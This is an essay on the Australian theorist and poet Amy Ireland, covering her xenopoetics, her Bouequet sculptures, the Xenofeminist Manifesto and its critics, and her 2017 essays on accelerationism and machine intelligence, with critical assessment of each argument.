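# Amy Ireland: writer, theorist and member of Laboria Cuboniks

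## Training, teaching and experimental poetry in Australia

Amy Ireland (born in Sydney in 1981) is an Australian theorist, experimental poet, editor and translator. She writes about technology and capitalism, and how much control humans have over them. Most readers come to her work through the *Xenofeminist Manifesto* (2015), written with the other members of the collective Laboria Cuboniks; two 2017 essays on modernity and machine intelligence; or *Cute Accelerationism* (2024), written with Maya B. Kronic. She has also been an editor at the British philosophy publisher Urbanomic since 2021, according to her author page at Herder, her Mexican publisher. She began this work as a doctoral student in Sydney, drawing on a small body of British theory from the 1990s.

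### The Ccru, hyperstition and accelerationism

That theory came from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or Ccru, which formed around Sadie Plant and Nick Land at the University of Warwick in the mid-1990s. Its members mixed philosophy with science, occultism and experimental sound, and wrote much of it as fiction. Brits, Gibson and Ireland (2016), in *Aesthetics After Finitude*, credit Plant with a feminist retelling of the history of technology. She looked forward to networks that would shift power towards women, queer people and anyone else excluded from the Western idea of the "human". Land was less interested in who would benefit. He read Immanuel Kant's philosophy as a defence mechanism in which the mind decides in advance how anything foreign may appear to it, so that nothing truly foreign gets in. Land later called this defence the "Human Security System", and he came to expect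 machines, more than philosophers, to break it.

"Hyperstition" is the Ccru's word for a fiction that helps make itself real by circulating. Chris Shambaugh's chapter in *Aesthetics After Finitude* presents the word's origin as a mock-scholarly tale about a 1949 reading group, but its notes give plainer examples. The novelist William Gibson wrote about "cyberspace" in 1984, and people then put money and effort into the idea until something like it existed. Traders adopted the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for how options ought to be priced, and their use of it pushed real prices towards the formula. An economist could accept the options example without believing in the occult. The causal link is less clear for cyberspace, since computer networks were already growing and nobody can say how much Gibson's novel added.

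Accelerationism is a family of theories holding that people should carry through or intensify the transforming processes of capitalism and technology rather than resist them. Its branches disagree about who or what benefits. Land sees capital and technology as a loop that feeds on its own output, with human beings as at best its instruments. Left accelerationists want to take over the same technologies for common use. Their founding text is the "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams. In a 2014 workshop talk that the journal Endnotes later republished, one critic summed up the ideal as a "rational, high-tech communist future". The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani, initially influenced by Land, developed a rationalist version. O'Sullivan's *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis* explains that in this version people use reason to revise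 the definition of the human, then revise it again in light of what follows, with no final definition in view. O'Sullivan objects that this leaves out feeling and much of what artists do. Ireland has drawn on both Land and the rationalists, relying on Land in her poetry and criticism but staying closer to the rationalists in her feminism.

### Doctoral research and teaching

Ireland did her doctoral research in creative writing at the School of the Arts and Media of the University of New South Wales. Her subject was xenopoetics, her name for writing practices that treat a work as coming from outside its author's intentions. AustLit, a database of Australian literature, had an entry on the research by October 2015. She was still writing the thesis in the fall of 2016, according to an interview that Schmaltz conducted for the magazine *CAROUSEL* and that appeared online as *From the Archive*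 (Schmaltz, 2021). Her biographical notes from these years mention no earlier degree and no finished thesis.

She taught creative writing at the same university and, according to a contributor's note in *Art and Australia*, also taught philosophy. By 2016 she was also an instructor at The New Centre for Research and Practice, an online school for philosophy and the arts, and a member of the Sonic Research Initiative at York University in Toronto. She had also worked closely with the Performing Arts Forum, an artist-run residency in France. Monoskop's *Amy Ireland* lists the same posts, along with performances in four countries and "rogue publications", some of which ended up in the National Library of Australia.

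### Aesthetics After Finitude

Ireland also co-convened a research group at New South Wales, Aesthetics After Finitude, which was publishing criticism online by April 2013. The group held a conference in February 2015. Baylee Brits, Prudence Gibson and Ireland edited the resulting book, which the Melbourne press re.press published in 2016.

They took the name from *After Finitude*, a book by the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux. Since Kant, most philosophers have accepted that people know the world only as it appears to them, not as it is without an observer. Meillassoux calls this position "correlationism", because it ties the world to the mind that thinks about it, and he tries to escape it by starting from its own premises. Correlationists must allow that things in themselves might differ from things as they appear. Meillassoux argues that this possibility must be real, because if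 it were only another appearance, correlationists could no longer say that there was anything beyond appearances that they didn't know. He concludes that they know absolutely that whatever exists, including the laws of nature, could be otherwise for no reason at all. From there he hopes to show that mathematics can give us knowledge of a world without observers. He thinks that what a physicist can measure about a fire doesn't depend on an observer, whereas the pain of a burn exists only if somebody feels it.

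This is awkward for artists, because aesthetics has always dealt with perception and feeling, where human beings are most limited. The book's editors call their attempt deliberately paradoxical. They try anyway because much of what now matters never shows up in anyone's experience, such as brain activity below the threshold of awareness, climate change, and financial markets too fast and complex for the people who work in them to follow. They also worried that philosophers would pursue the nonhuman world with science and mathematics and leave art behind. They do not think they solved the problem, but they are clearer about what will not solve it, above all the "object-oriented" philosophy of Graham Harman, which was then popular in the art world. Harman holds that the real core of every object is hidden from every other object. Brits and colleagues reply that he unjustifiably treats a limit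 on human knowledge as a fact about things.

Ireland's own chapter, "Noise: An Ontology of the Avant-garde", owes more to Land than to Meillassoux. She begins with H.P. Lovecraft's horror story *At the Mountains of Madness*. A geologist named Dyer sees a monstrous city hanging over an Antarctic mountain range. The mist shifts, the city breaks up, and he decides with relief that it was a mirage. Later he crosses the mountains and finds the city. The mirage was a reflection of it, distorted by ice-dust in the air. Ireland redraws the scene as a diagram from communication theory, in which the city transmits a signal, the dust and light interfere with it, and Dyer receives what is left.

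She then applies the same diagram to Kant. For Kant, the mind imposes space, time and twelve basic concepts, including cause, on whatever reaches it, producing an orderly world that all human beings share. From the receiving end, the mind cleans up the signal, but Ireland argues that from the transmitting end, the mind is the interference. She draws this reversal from the French philosopher Michel Serres, who emphasised that the French word *parasite* also means static. In a fable he retells, rats feasting in a house scatter when the master approaches, but he got up only because they had woken him, so each side is noise to the other.

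Ireland then goes beyond the idea that noise depends on the observer. She separates "hot" noise, the unformed and productive stuff of the world before any mind has sorted it, from the "cold" noise of human order, and describes avant-garde art as hot noise breaking into the cold. She cites as evidence a banquet of the German Press Association at which Filippo Marinetti, the founder of Futurism, drunkenly roared out his poem "The Raid on Adrianople", complete with machine noises, then slid to the floor, pulling the tablecloth, food and wine down with him.

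The wonderful scene proves little. Marinetti certainly disrupted a dinner, but whether anything from beyond human experience came through him is the point in dispute. He is also an odd emblem for the overthrow of order, since he supported Mussolini. A deeper problem is that the step from "the mind filters the world" to "the unfiltered world is hot and generative" looks a lot like the move the editors fault Harman for. A human being drew both diagrams, including the one from the city's side. The more modest half of the argument holds up better. It is that what counts as signal or interference depends on who is listening, and that Kant looked at this from only one side.

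### Xenopoetics and *Bouequet*

Xenopoetics, whose prefix means "stranger" or "alien", applies the same line of thought to making poems. Ireland traces the word to Negarestani's *Cyclonopedia*, where it refers to a work composed from distorted materials, with missing pages and scenes that leak from the future into the past. In the interview with Schmaltz, she gave three axioms: more communication goes on in the world than human beings can take in or represent; the less control people exert, the more of it gets through; and "True novelty arises from unaffordability", meaning that it comes from what people cannot take in.

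If that is right, a poem records a contact that its author did not intend and could not fully understand. Ireland finds precedents in Arthur Rimbaud, who wrote that "I is another", and in W.B. Yeats, who took material for his poems from the spirit "instructors" that his wife George reported hearing. Ireland returns to the Yeats episode in "The Poememenon" (2017). She thinks such contacts are old and were once called magic, but that machines have now automated them.

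She does not argue for the axioms, and the one about novelty is the hardest to accept as it stands. Mathematicians and chess players regularly produce new things through deliberate work well within their grasp. These are counterexamples unless the word "true" is meant to exclude them.

Ireland applied these ideas in the project *Bouequet*, whose title combines *bouquet* with *boue*, French for mud. *Bouequet, or a joke about the language of flowers* (Ireland, 2015) contains three short poems responding to texts on poetic abstraction by Stéphane Mallarmé, Georges Bataille and the contemporary philosopher Ian Bogost. She was still adjusting the method when she described it to Schmaltz, and said she was not sure the early poems did what they needed to do.

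Ireland begins by writing a very short poem around homophones, some of which are single words and some of which appear only when the end of one word runs into the beginning of the next. She then transcribes the poem into the International Phonetic Alphabet, which has one symbol for each speech sound, and deletes all the spaces and punctuation. In an invented example, not one of Ireland's, the string /əneɪm/ can be read as "a name" or "an aim". A poem with three independent ambiguities of this kind would have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings. Ireland reports that each of her poems has at least eight fully coherent readings, with no sounds left over.

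Next she turns the sounds into shapes, using a three-dimensional alphabet she designed on a computer. Each speech sound has its own form, loosely based on how she imagines it would look. She strings the forms along a line, winds the line into a ball so that it has no necessary beginning or end, and prints the ball in black polyamide, a kind of nylon. The objects are about the size of a tennis ball and look, she says, like "debased flowers".

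Anyone with the key can turn the shapes back into sounds, but no procedure can identify the words Ireland started from, because several different texts produce the same string of sounds. Removing the spaces causes this ambiguity, and the sculpture adds only the loss of a fixed starting point. Ireland herself states that the original is beyond recovery only if somebody suppresses the written text. A clever reader might then still guess the original but could never confirm the guess.

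One can also read a *Bouequet* as pure sound or throw it at something, which explains why her biographies often mention "projectiles." Ireland meant the objects as camouflage, too. She reasoned that hardly anyone reads poetry on purpose, so she made poems that could pass for designer ornaments and enter homes and offices that way. She knew of quite a few people who displayed one without knowing that it contained a text.

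As author, Ireland withdraws less than the axioms suggest. She chose the homophones and designed the alphabet, and readings count as coherent when they make sense to people. She gives up only her say over which reading is correct.

She kept the principle in later work. The Barbican arts centre in London commissioned *Module 3* for the catalogue of its exhibition *AI: More than Human*. It is the last in a series of three such poems, which readers can download and print. The Barbican describes the series as using artificial intelligence to rearrange the linear order of language, but homophones and missing word boundaries again obscure an original text. In 2016 Ireland was also working with the cyberfeminist artist Linda Dement on a digital text modelled on cancer cells. Its units would double and mutate, so neither artist could know in advance what the text would become.

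### The dispute with Keston Sutherland

Poets were already arguing about whether poetry can do without a human subject. Keston Sutherland, an English poet who has published many essays on Marx, according to The Poetry Project's *Keston Sutherland*, had attacked the idea that it can in "Theses on Antisubjectivist Dogma". His main target was conceptual poetry, whose best-known practitioner, Kenneth Goldsmith, presents copied or transcribed language as art. Ireland told Schmaltz that the essay annoyed her "hugely, in a good way".

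The Poetry Foundation's *Keston Sutherland on 'Anti-subjectivity' & Conceptualism* (2013) contains extracts in which Sutherland argues that hostility to the self in art is Romantic in origin and exactly as old as the art of self-expression it claims to replace. He says that poets who call the self obsolete have borrowed their talk of obsolescence from the trade in nineteenth-century French painting and left out the revolutions that surrounded it. He adds that none of them has given a coherent account of the "subject" they say they have expelled. Sutherland regards the Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser as the main source of anti-subjectivism in twentieth-century theory and, following Jacques Rancière, argues that Althusser's ban on subjectivism amounted to a ban on workers speaking for themselves.

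Sutherland gives an example in an email in Caesura's *Notes on Safe Conceptualisms*. Goldsmith's book *Soliloquy* is a transcript of his own speech. If it were a transcript of a homeless person's speech instead, Sutherland writes, it would give a voice to suffering, so it could not also "avoid subjectivity", and Goldsmith could not accept it as properly conceptual.

Ireland grants a lot of this. She has no more patience than Sutherland with poets who pose as a radical vanguard, and she makes fun of Goldsmith's suits. But she thinks Sutherland confuses the posing with antihumanism itself. She accepts his charge that antihumanism is metaphysical, and says she is happy to defend it as a materialist metaphysics. She also calls him uncritical in return. He relies on the idea, which goes back to Hegel, that people become subjects through their labour and can then deliberately remake society, and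 Ireland finds that "ridiculously inflated" beside actual politics. She objects too that he imagines history as a line, saying that "dialecticians can't see networks."

Ireland turns to the Italian novelist Italo Calvino for a positive account of writing without a controlling author. Calvino thought of literature as a game in which a writer combines elements of language until some combination takes on a meaning that nobody planned. He attributed this to the Freudian unconscious. Ireland keeps his account of the process but replaces the Freudian unconscious with the "machinic unconscious" of Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, a productive force that does not belong to any person.

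Ireland is better placed to meet Sutherland's demand for an account of the subject than the poets he had in mind. Her "Noise" chapter describes the subject as a filter that makes the world intelligible by discarding most of it. She has much less of an answer to the political charge. Hegel's theory of labour may well be inflated, but it would still be a loss if workers, or the homeless, could not speak as themselves in poetry. *Bouequet* escapes this objection because Ireland scrambles only her own voice in it, but a general theory of poetry would not.

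Ireland pursued her own politics through Laboria Cuboniks, which she had helped to found in Berlin in 2014. When Schmaltz asked what connected xenopoetics to xenofeminism, she answered, "A rift." With the collective, she treated reason as an inhuman force that anybody could use for emancipation, but as a xenopoet she considered that view "an inexcusable concession to humanism". She had no plans to choose between the two projects and said the tension kept both alive for her.

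## Laboria Cuboniks and the Xenofeminist Manifesto

### How the collective formed

Laboria Cuboniks began in the summer of 2014, when six women who barely knew one another came together at a conference on rationalism at the Haus der Kulturen der Welt, an arts centre in Berlin. The group's *New Vectors from Xenofeminism* names Reza Negarestani and Peter Wolfendale as the organisers. Ireland told Schmaltz that the event had loose ties to left accelerationism and to a "New Rationalism" in philosophy, and that critics, most of them men, were attacking this turn to reason as misogynist and reactionary. The six also had objections to the project, but it annoyed them that people who claimed to speak for women's emancipation had left out the women involved. The critics had also overlooked how much accelerationism owed to earlier feminist writers on technology, such as Shulamith Firestone, Donna Haraway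 and Sadie Plant. One evening in a bar, the women decided to answer. A couple of months later, back home in different time zones, they were writing a manifesto together online, often in the middle of the night.

The blogger aly (2020), in *Xenofeminism*, lists the six as Diann Bauer, Katrina Burch, Lucca Fraser, Helen Hester, Amy Ireland and Patricia Reed. Their shared name, Laboria Cuboniks, is an anagram of Nicolas Bourbaki, the pseudonym of a group of mostly French mathematicians who worked for abstraction, generality and rigour in their subject. The women found it in Berlin by trading increasingly silly versions of Bourbaki's name. They call Laboria "she" and describe her as a hyperstition. Heft (2021), in *Xenofeminism*, quotes Fraser's recollection that they had lightly hoped she would be a mask anyone could put on. Since they wrote as one character, readers cannot tell which lines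 of the manifesto are Ireland's.

Members read the manifesto aloud at its launch at the Schinkel Pavillon in Berlin in late May 2015. Annie Goh, an artist and researcher who was there, remembers an excited audience that found it somewhat cryptic. Goh (2019) reports in *Appropriating the Alien* that a German translation was already in print in the anthology *Dea ex Machina*, and that by 2019 the text existed in twelve languages. The English text, *Xenofeminism: A Politics for Alienation*, went online around the time of the launch. Verso published it as a pocket book, Laboria Cuboniks's *Xenofeminist Manifesto* (2018), and the collective gave the proceeds to Sisters Uncut, a British feminist direct-action group. Hester's own book, *Xenofeminism*, came out the same year.

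The members say the manifesto is the only thing all six have made together. Since then they have worked alone, in smaller groups, or with other people. In 2014 they invited VNS Matrix, the Australian artists who had published a *Cyberfeminist Manifesto* in 1991, to a seminar, and VNS Matrix accepted at once. Joint zines, talks and performances followed, including a large piece for the 20th Biennale of Sydney. Members also wrote a libretto with Virginia Barratt of VNS Matrix, and the collective introduced a Spanish book, *Nuevos vectores del xenofeminismo*. Other people have also published under the name of xenofeminism, which the collective welcomes. Because the work is spread among so many people, it is hard to say what would count as Laboria Cuboniks being active in 2025 or 2026, or having stopped.

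### The argument of the manifesto

The manifesto, which Glass Bead's *Xenofeminism* reproduces in full, consists of 27 short paragraphs. The collective numbered them from 0x00 to 0x1A, in the hexadecimal notation programmers use, and grouped them under the names of processor flags, such as "Carry" and "Overflow". The prose is more like a political speech than an academic discussion, but it contains an argument that can be analyzed.

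The Xenofeminist Manifesto starts from alienation and argues that freedom requires more of it rather than less. In Karl Marx's early writings, alienation is a loss that workers suffer when the thing they make stands over them as a foreign power. Laboria Cuboniks reply that nobody ever had a natural, unalienated self to lose. People have to build their freedom, and each step takes them further from the conditions they started in. In their later essay, the members put this less paradoxically, describing alienation as the gap between what exists and what people can understand or imagine. For example, individuals feel some effects of climate change, but nobody experiences the whole of it, so they have to reason their way to the rest.

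The manifesto uses "alienation" in too many senses. Goh counts four: a general modern malaise, the exclusion of women, the alien of science fiction, and Marx's estranged labour. More distance from inherited ideas might well free people, but more exclusion or estranged labour would not. In remarks that Heft quotes, Fraser later called the term "needlessly confusing" and admitted that it had appealed partly because it seemed contrarian.

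Laboria Cuboniks next deny that nature has any authority over how people ought to live. They combine what they call "ontological naturalism" and "normative anti-naturalism". Ontological naturalism is the view that nothing exists outside nature, so science can study anything and technology can alter it. Normative anti-naturalism is the view that a thing's being natural does not make it right. For example, someone can consider short sight natural and still wear glasses. The manifesto therefore closes with the slogan "If nature is unjust, change nature!"

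Aly finds a contradiction here, because the collective treats nature as a prison to escape in one passage and as all there is in another. Aly traces this to two predecessors, Haraway and Firestone. Haraway held that people are already cyborgs, mixtures of organism and machine with no outside to escape to, whereas Firestone wanted technology to free women from the biology of reproduction. Distinguishing fact from value removes most of the contradiction, though not from the slogan. Only what people do or fail to do about a biological fact can be unjust, not the fact itself.

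The same premise explains why the collective dislikes the defence that queer and trans people were "born this way". Even if it is true, it makes their freedom depend on a finding in biology. The collective also calls for "gender abolition", by which it means that the traits now sorted into masculine and feminine would no longer decide who has power over whom. People would keep those traits, and variety would increase rather than disappear ("Let a hundred sexes bloom!").

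The collective argues that calling reason patriarchal by nature concedes defeat, since women would then have to give up the best tool they have for changing their situation. This alone doesn't show that the claim is false, because a discouraging claim can still be true. The better argument is that a scientific result is no more or less correct because of the sex of the person who found it. If men dominate science, science is failing by its own standard, and feminists can use that standard against the men. The members later added that being able to build a technology does not mean anyone should. They applied this to artificial intelligence, which they described as still in its infancy, and warned that building it on norms blind to gender, race and class could entrench those inequalities.

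Ireland regards this endorsement of reason as the main difference between xenofeminism and the cyberfeminism of the 1990s, though she told Schmaltz that it reflected a different historical moment more than a disagreement in principle. Early internet users typed to one another and could leave their bodies out of it, but the collective thinks that later, more visual platforms brought back the old policing of gender. It also thinks that feminists now have to work on hormones, housing and factories as much as on the virtual world.

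Laboria Cuboniks' most concrete example is hormones. Doctors and other official gatekeepers used to control access to hormones, but online black-market pharmacies and public archives of knowledge about how they work let people obtain and use them without permission. Laboria Cuboniks consider this a real gain in freedom, but they do not want to replace the rule of bureaucrats with the rule of the market. They ask whether people could create a medical equivalent of free software by combining 3D-printed drugs, telemedicine abortion clinics and forums on do-it-yourself hormone therapy into one open platform.

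Laboria Cuboniks pose this attractive idea as a question, but the comparison with software is limited. Copying a program costs almost nothing, and the person who finds a bug can usually fix it and try again. With hormones, somebody has to make each dose, test it for purity and look after the patient if something goes wrong. The manifesto warns against the "foolhardy endangerment of lives" but does not suggest who would do this work or pay for it.

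The last step is a universal politics. The collective complains that left-wing movements understand capitalism as a global system but oppose it with local gestures. Many distrust anything universal because past universals were false, mistaking the male for the sexless and the white for the raceless. Laboria Cuboniks want to replace these with a universal built by connecting local struggles. Ireland told Schmaltz that politics has to begin in local situations because that is where people live, but that purely local movements lack the momentum to deal with something like ecological collapse.

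### Race, labour and the missing agent

Goh doubts that this universalism differs much from the European kind. At the Berlin launch, someone asked how the "xeno" in the name related to xenophobia. She recalls the answer being that some of the authors were queer, some trans and some mothers, and that all were white and from the Global North. She thinks the manifesto has the same gap, because the sentence "We are all alienated" overlooks people whom colonists and slave owners treated as less than human. Aimé Césaire, the Martinican poet, called the Négritude movement a struggle against alienation, and he would not have seen more alienation as freedom. Goh adds that Enlightenment reason developed together with colonial violence, so feminists cannot adopt it as if it were untainted.

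The collective anticipated part of this criticism. The manifesto warns that without a reworked universal, the abolition of race would remain "a tacit white-supremacism". The members have since pointed out that the Greek *xenos* could mean a stranger, an enemy or a guest, and that the Greeks had a duty of hospitality towards strangers. Heft argues that the manifesto's "we" is an invitation that anyone may accept, and does not imply that everyone suffers equally. But he accepts that speaking "as no one in particular" often ends up protecting the status quo.

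The collective promises a politics for every human "regardless of race" in the Glass Bead text and "cutting across race" in the Verso edition. The Verso wording is better because it doesn't suggest that race can be set aside. But neither phrase, nor the Greek etymology, answers Goh's objection, which is about history. The collective names the danger of a white universalism without explaining how its own universalism would avoid this.

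Goh is less convincing when she holds the prefix against them because Nick Land, who later turned to the far right, was fond of it too. Xenogothic's *Piss Gauntlet* (2019), a furious blog post defending the collective, accuses Goh and other critics of reducing a varied field to Land and ignoring everything written since the manifesto. Ireland's debt to Land does go well beyond a prefix, however, and some critics have singled her out. According to aly, the feminist writer Sophie Lewis praised Hester's version of xenofeminism and dismissed Ireland's statements as "esoteric, ecstatic and/or nihilist-apolitical". In an extract in e-flux's *Which Xenofeminism?*, Lewis argues more broadly that six women with quite different politics wrote the manifesto, so there are several xenofeminisms to choose from.

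A Marxist objection concerns work. In an essay for the magazine *Mute*, Jules Joanne Gleeson insists that alienation is "a relational feature of class domination" and has nothing to do with losing one's authentic self. On that definition, a politics in favour of alienation looks baffling. Heft replies that Laboria Cuboniks explicitly oppose class domination, and that they use "alienation" to mean the uprooting of a supposedly authentic self, a sense also present in the young Marx. This reply clarifies the term but doesn't supply an account of labour, an omission Goh criticises more forcefully than Gleeson does in defining alienation. Following the critic Benjamin Noys, Goh argues that speeding up technology doesn't solve the problem of work under capitalism, and that accelerationists conflate very different kinds of exploitation.

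The Xenofeminist Manifesto mentions the monotonous, badly paid jobs of women in electronics factories. It also discusses the household, where people who want to live outside the nuclear family must either withdraw from the economy, as communes do, or carry several burdens at once, as single parents do. The collective concludes that feminists have to change the economy and the home together.

It is much less clear who would do so. Goh calls the subject of xenofeminism vague, and Hester, in *Sapience + Care*, writes that it is neither woman nor human, if those words mean separate, self-contained things. This leaves open who the subject is. The collective prefers to call xenofeminism a "platform" that different groups can adapt, but people who use the same platform need not have a common plan. This is a serious weakness by the manifesto's own standard, because it criticises radicals who want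 global change without large-scale organisation and so build very little.

In September 2026, *If Nature Is Unjust* (Brett, 2026) returned to the question of who bears the burden of the speed that accelerationists celebrate. Brett reads the collective and Hester alongside McKenzie Wark and Aria Dean, whose "blaccelerationism" connects accelerationism with Black radical thought. The manifesto partly answers the question. Besides the electronics workers, the collective names Ghanaian villages where rich countries dump their electronic waste, and calls such conditions "a target for elimination". But it doesn't say whether ending these conditions should come before or after developing new technology.

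### Two projects at odds

The rift that Ireland described to Schmaltz between xenofeminism and xenopoetics is about whether the power to act lies with humans or with the nonhuman. As a xenofeminist, she expects people to become more capable by taking in new concepts and machines, and so to gain more control over their bodies and institutions. As a xenopoet, she expects them to run into a hard limit, beyond which other kinds of thinking flourish, and to turn out not to matter much. She admitted that this was a simplification. Both projects are materialist, hostile to identity politics and opposed to a simple linear view of time.

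Ireland keeps both projects partly on principle. She does not believe in a single, unified self, so she offers her own inconsistency as a "perverse proof-of-work" of that belief and calls it "a positive contradiction". That argument would excuse anyone who held two incompatible opinions. Her more practical reason, that the tension keeps both projects alive for her, is good enough for much of what she does. A person can campaign for access to hormones this year and still expect that, in the long run, humans will not control history. But "collective self-mastery", which the manifesto twice sets as a goal, conflicts with her poetics. If more reaches us from outside when we exert less control, as she holds there, then self-mastery shuts out what she is listening for.

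## Two essays of 2017 on modernity and machine intelligence

In 2017 Ireland published two essays from the xenopoetic side of her divided position. In both, technology slips out of human control, and she writes about this with more excitement than alarm. "The Poememenon", which Urbanomic had put online by early May, is about history, capitalism and poetry. "Black Circuit", from the March issue of *e-flux journal*, is about women and artificial intelligence. She takes most of her theory from Nick Land in the first and Sadie Plant in the second, and quotes them so heavily that readers can easily mistake their claims for hers. She also mixes fact with invention and rarely says which is which.

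### Yeats's cones

In "The Poememenon", Ireland (2017) starts from a diagram in *A Vision*, the mystical book that Yeats based on his wife's automatic writing. The diagram shows two cones, one upside down inside the other. Spirals that Yeats called gyres turn inside them, and as one widens the other narrows, so one tendency gains exactly what the other loses. When a cone completes its sequence, the movement jumps from its narrow end to the wide end of the other cone, which then takes over.

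As a model of history, the diagram describes cycles of about two thousand years, each with 28 phases. Four phases are crises and the other 24 form eight groups of three, which makes twelve gyres. The last gyre of the present cycle turns in 2050, and a crisis early in the twenty-second century begins the next cycle. Yeats dropped these dates from the 1937 edition, and Ireland also sets them aside, but she keeps the pattern, in which a religious age of unity and dogma gives way to a secular age of multiplicity. People living in the old age can't see past the change, though anyone who can read the diagram knows it is coming.

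Ireland recounts the diagram's origin as if it were history. Michael Robartes finds it in a 1594 book propping up the furniture in his Cracow bedsit and traces it to an Arabian sect called the Judwalis. Yeats invented Robartes, his sceptical friend Owen Aherne, the book and the sect. Ireland adds a researcher named Fiona Xia, once a student of one of the Ccru's made-up academics, who deciphers the sect's lost source in Iraq and finds that it begins with the opening lines of Land's 1990s essay "Meltdown".

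The joke contains a serious comparison, since Ireland thinks Land's theory of capitalism is a cybernetic version of the gyres. Both men picture history as a spiral. But Yeats's two tendencies balance each other and keep changing places, while in a runaway process nothing shrinks to offset what grows.

### Three kinds of circuit

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, was mainly interested in negative feedback. A thermostat uses it to cancel out changes in temperature. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. In "Circuitries" (1992), which Ireland quotes, Land complains that Wiener lumped together two kinds of runaway: short-range circuits, like the howling microphone, which only get bigger until they hit a limit, and long-range circuits, which last because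 they redesign themselves as they grow. Guariento (2017) quotes a description of such feedback as "neither homeostatic, nor amplificatory, but escalative".

For Land, the circuit that Marx wrote as M–C–M′ drives modern history. An owner uses money to buy commodities, including labour and machines, and sells what they produce for more money. An owner who starts with $100, earns 10 per cent a year and reinvests everything has $110 after one year, $121 after two, about $259 after ten and about $11,739 after fifty. Although the yearly gain has risen from $10 to more than $1,000, this is still only amplification, because the rate of return has not changed. Escalation begins when the owner spends the profit on a better machine that raises the return to 15 per cent, and later on machines that help design better machines.

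Ireland concludes that a circuit that keeps this up for long enough will change in kind, not just in size. She calls this a catastrophe, from the Greek for "turn", and says that, viewed indifferently, the word means novelty. Her conclusion doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Water changes in kind when it boils, but nobody could have predicted steam knowing only that the water was getting hotter. Similarly, $11,739 is only more money than $100. Predicting what the growth turns into, and when, would take a good deal of knowledge about particular technologies and societies.

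### Anastrophe and teleoplexy

Plant and Land used "anastrophe" for the same upheaval seen from its end: "Catastrophe is the past coming apart. Anastrophe is the future coming together." People living through the change see their institutions fail, while someone looking back would see the parts of something new joining up.

Ireland means more than hindsight by this, because she follows Land in thinking that the future acts on the present. Land's argument starts from entropy, or disorder, which increases over time and so gives time its direction. Living things and economies build up order, so Land suggests that they run against time. To people stuck in ordinary time, capitalism then looks like "an invasion from the future". But a freezer also creates order when it makes ice, and it heats the kitchen as it does so, so disorder increases overall and nothing runs backwards in time. Anastrophe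 is a good name for a change of viewpoint, but the physics does not show that the future acts on the present.

Land coined "teleoplexy" in an essay of that name, published by Urbanomic. The essay starts from the ordinary economic idea that people put off consumption to improve the equipment they produce with. Land thinks that as people put more and more of their effort into building better machines, the machines, first built as means to human ends, become the end and the people become the means. Ireland illustrates this with Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which machines "serve that they may rule" and reward people for scrapping them in favour of better ones. She thinks calling capitalism bad is a platitude and calling it cunning is much more interesting. Land dismissed the question "Do we want capitalism?" as naive, and Ireland asks instead what capitalism wants with you.

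Capitalism probably doesn't want anything. Land himself prefers the term "teleonomy", which biologists use for apparent purpose without a planner. Wings are for flying in this sense, because ancestors with better wings left more offspring. Similarly, companies that reinvest in better machinery tend to drive out those that don't, so the economy comes to look designed for accumulation. This idea is respectable, and it supports half of teleoplexy, since growth can dominate a society without anyone intending it. But it explains wings by what worked in the past, so it doesn't show that birds or capital are heading toward a particular end.

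Positive feedback doesn't make an outcome inevitable, because the process continues only until something stops it, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect. Which limit comes first is a question of fact. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a critical article on Land's philosophy of capital, sets the singularity he expects against the climate crisis and questions whether capital can break away from human beings at all. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa, on whom *A Marxist heresy?* draws, understands acceleration less dramatically, as the basic way people experience time in modern societies. People may well feel swept along by something even if it isn't heading anywhere.

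Ireland places the essay within "unconditional accelerationism" in her footnotes, which a Brazilian journal printed with the Portuguese translation, *The Poememenon* (Ireland, 2025). The label was then new, though the ideas came mostly from Land. She notes that its adherents disagree with left accelerationists about whether politics is possible. That question remains open if no process has a fate.

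### Writing without authors or readers

Most of the theory up to this point is Land's, but Ireland adds the "poememenon", her word for what the same hidden process does in poetry. She argues that since Gutenberg, innovative writers have overthrown one authority after another, including regular metre, the canon and the genius. She thinks it would be dishonest of them to stop when their own place as human authors is next.

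She leads up to this by quoting at length from "Circuitries" (1992), where Land predicts that artificial intelligence might surpass biological intelligence in "a few decades" and that human culture will dissolve into it. Ireland offers no timetable of her own.

In Ireland's account, the author is the first to disappear. She borrows from the critic Brian Reed, who compares the work of conceptual poets to dreary data entry. Kenneth Goldsmith, whom she had mocked to Schmaltz, unwittingly supports her argument here. Computer programs take the process further, and Ireland gives two examples in her notes. Darby Larson's *Irritant* starts with a set of 70 words and replaces one of them every 4,000 words until the whole set has changed, producing a single paragraph more than 600 pages long. Nick Montfort's *Megawatt* takes the most mechanical passages of Samuel Beckett's novel *Watt* and uses Beckett's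 own methods to generate much more text like them.

Then the reader disappears, because nobody can read such books in the ordinary way; people skim them or only know about them. Ireland writes that "we should not deprive literature of the pleasure of watching us die". She recommends "thanatonic reading", from the Greek word for death, in which readers deliberately give up their wish for entertainment and a human scale, and enjoy doing so.

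Larson and Montfort are still authors, however, because they wrote the programs, chose the material and put their names on the results. Ireland admits that a programmer may still dictate the text, but calls this one step in an exponential process of automation, for which she gives no measurements. She also points to Weird Sun Twitter, a group of accounts that she took to be learning programs released on the site. She says in a note that its origin is unclear and that human imitators had joined in. This supports only the much smaller claim that people can't always tell a person from a program.

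By 2025 and 2026 automated writing was widespread, but it looked nothing like *Irritant*. Companies had trained language models on large amounts of human writing and then adjusted them to suit their users, so typical machine prose was polite and easy to read. Ireland was right that machines would take over much of the work of authors. She had also expected readers to disappear, but machines took over this work by producing prose that readers liked.

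### Parsons, Babalon and Dartmouth

"Black Circuit" (Ireland, 2017) opens in the Mojave Desert in January 1946, where the rocket scientist Jack Parsons, a follower of the English occultist Aleister Crowley, is performing rituals to bring the female demon Babalon to earth. According to Ireland, Parsons expected a human child and suspended the rituals when none came. In 1949 he wrote that Babalon would appear "within seven years". The Dartmouth conference launched artificial intelligence as a field in 1956, "exactly seven years later" in Ireland's words, and she says the field's name appears in no written record before that year. She hints that the summoning had worked and that the demon had come as a machine.

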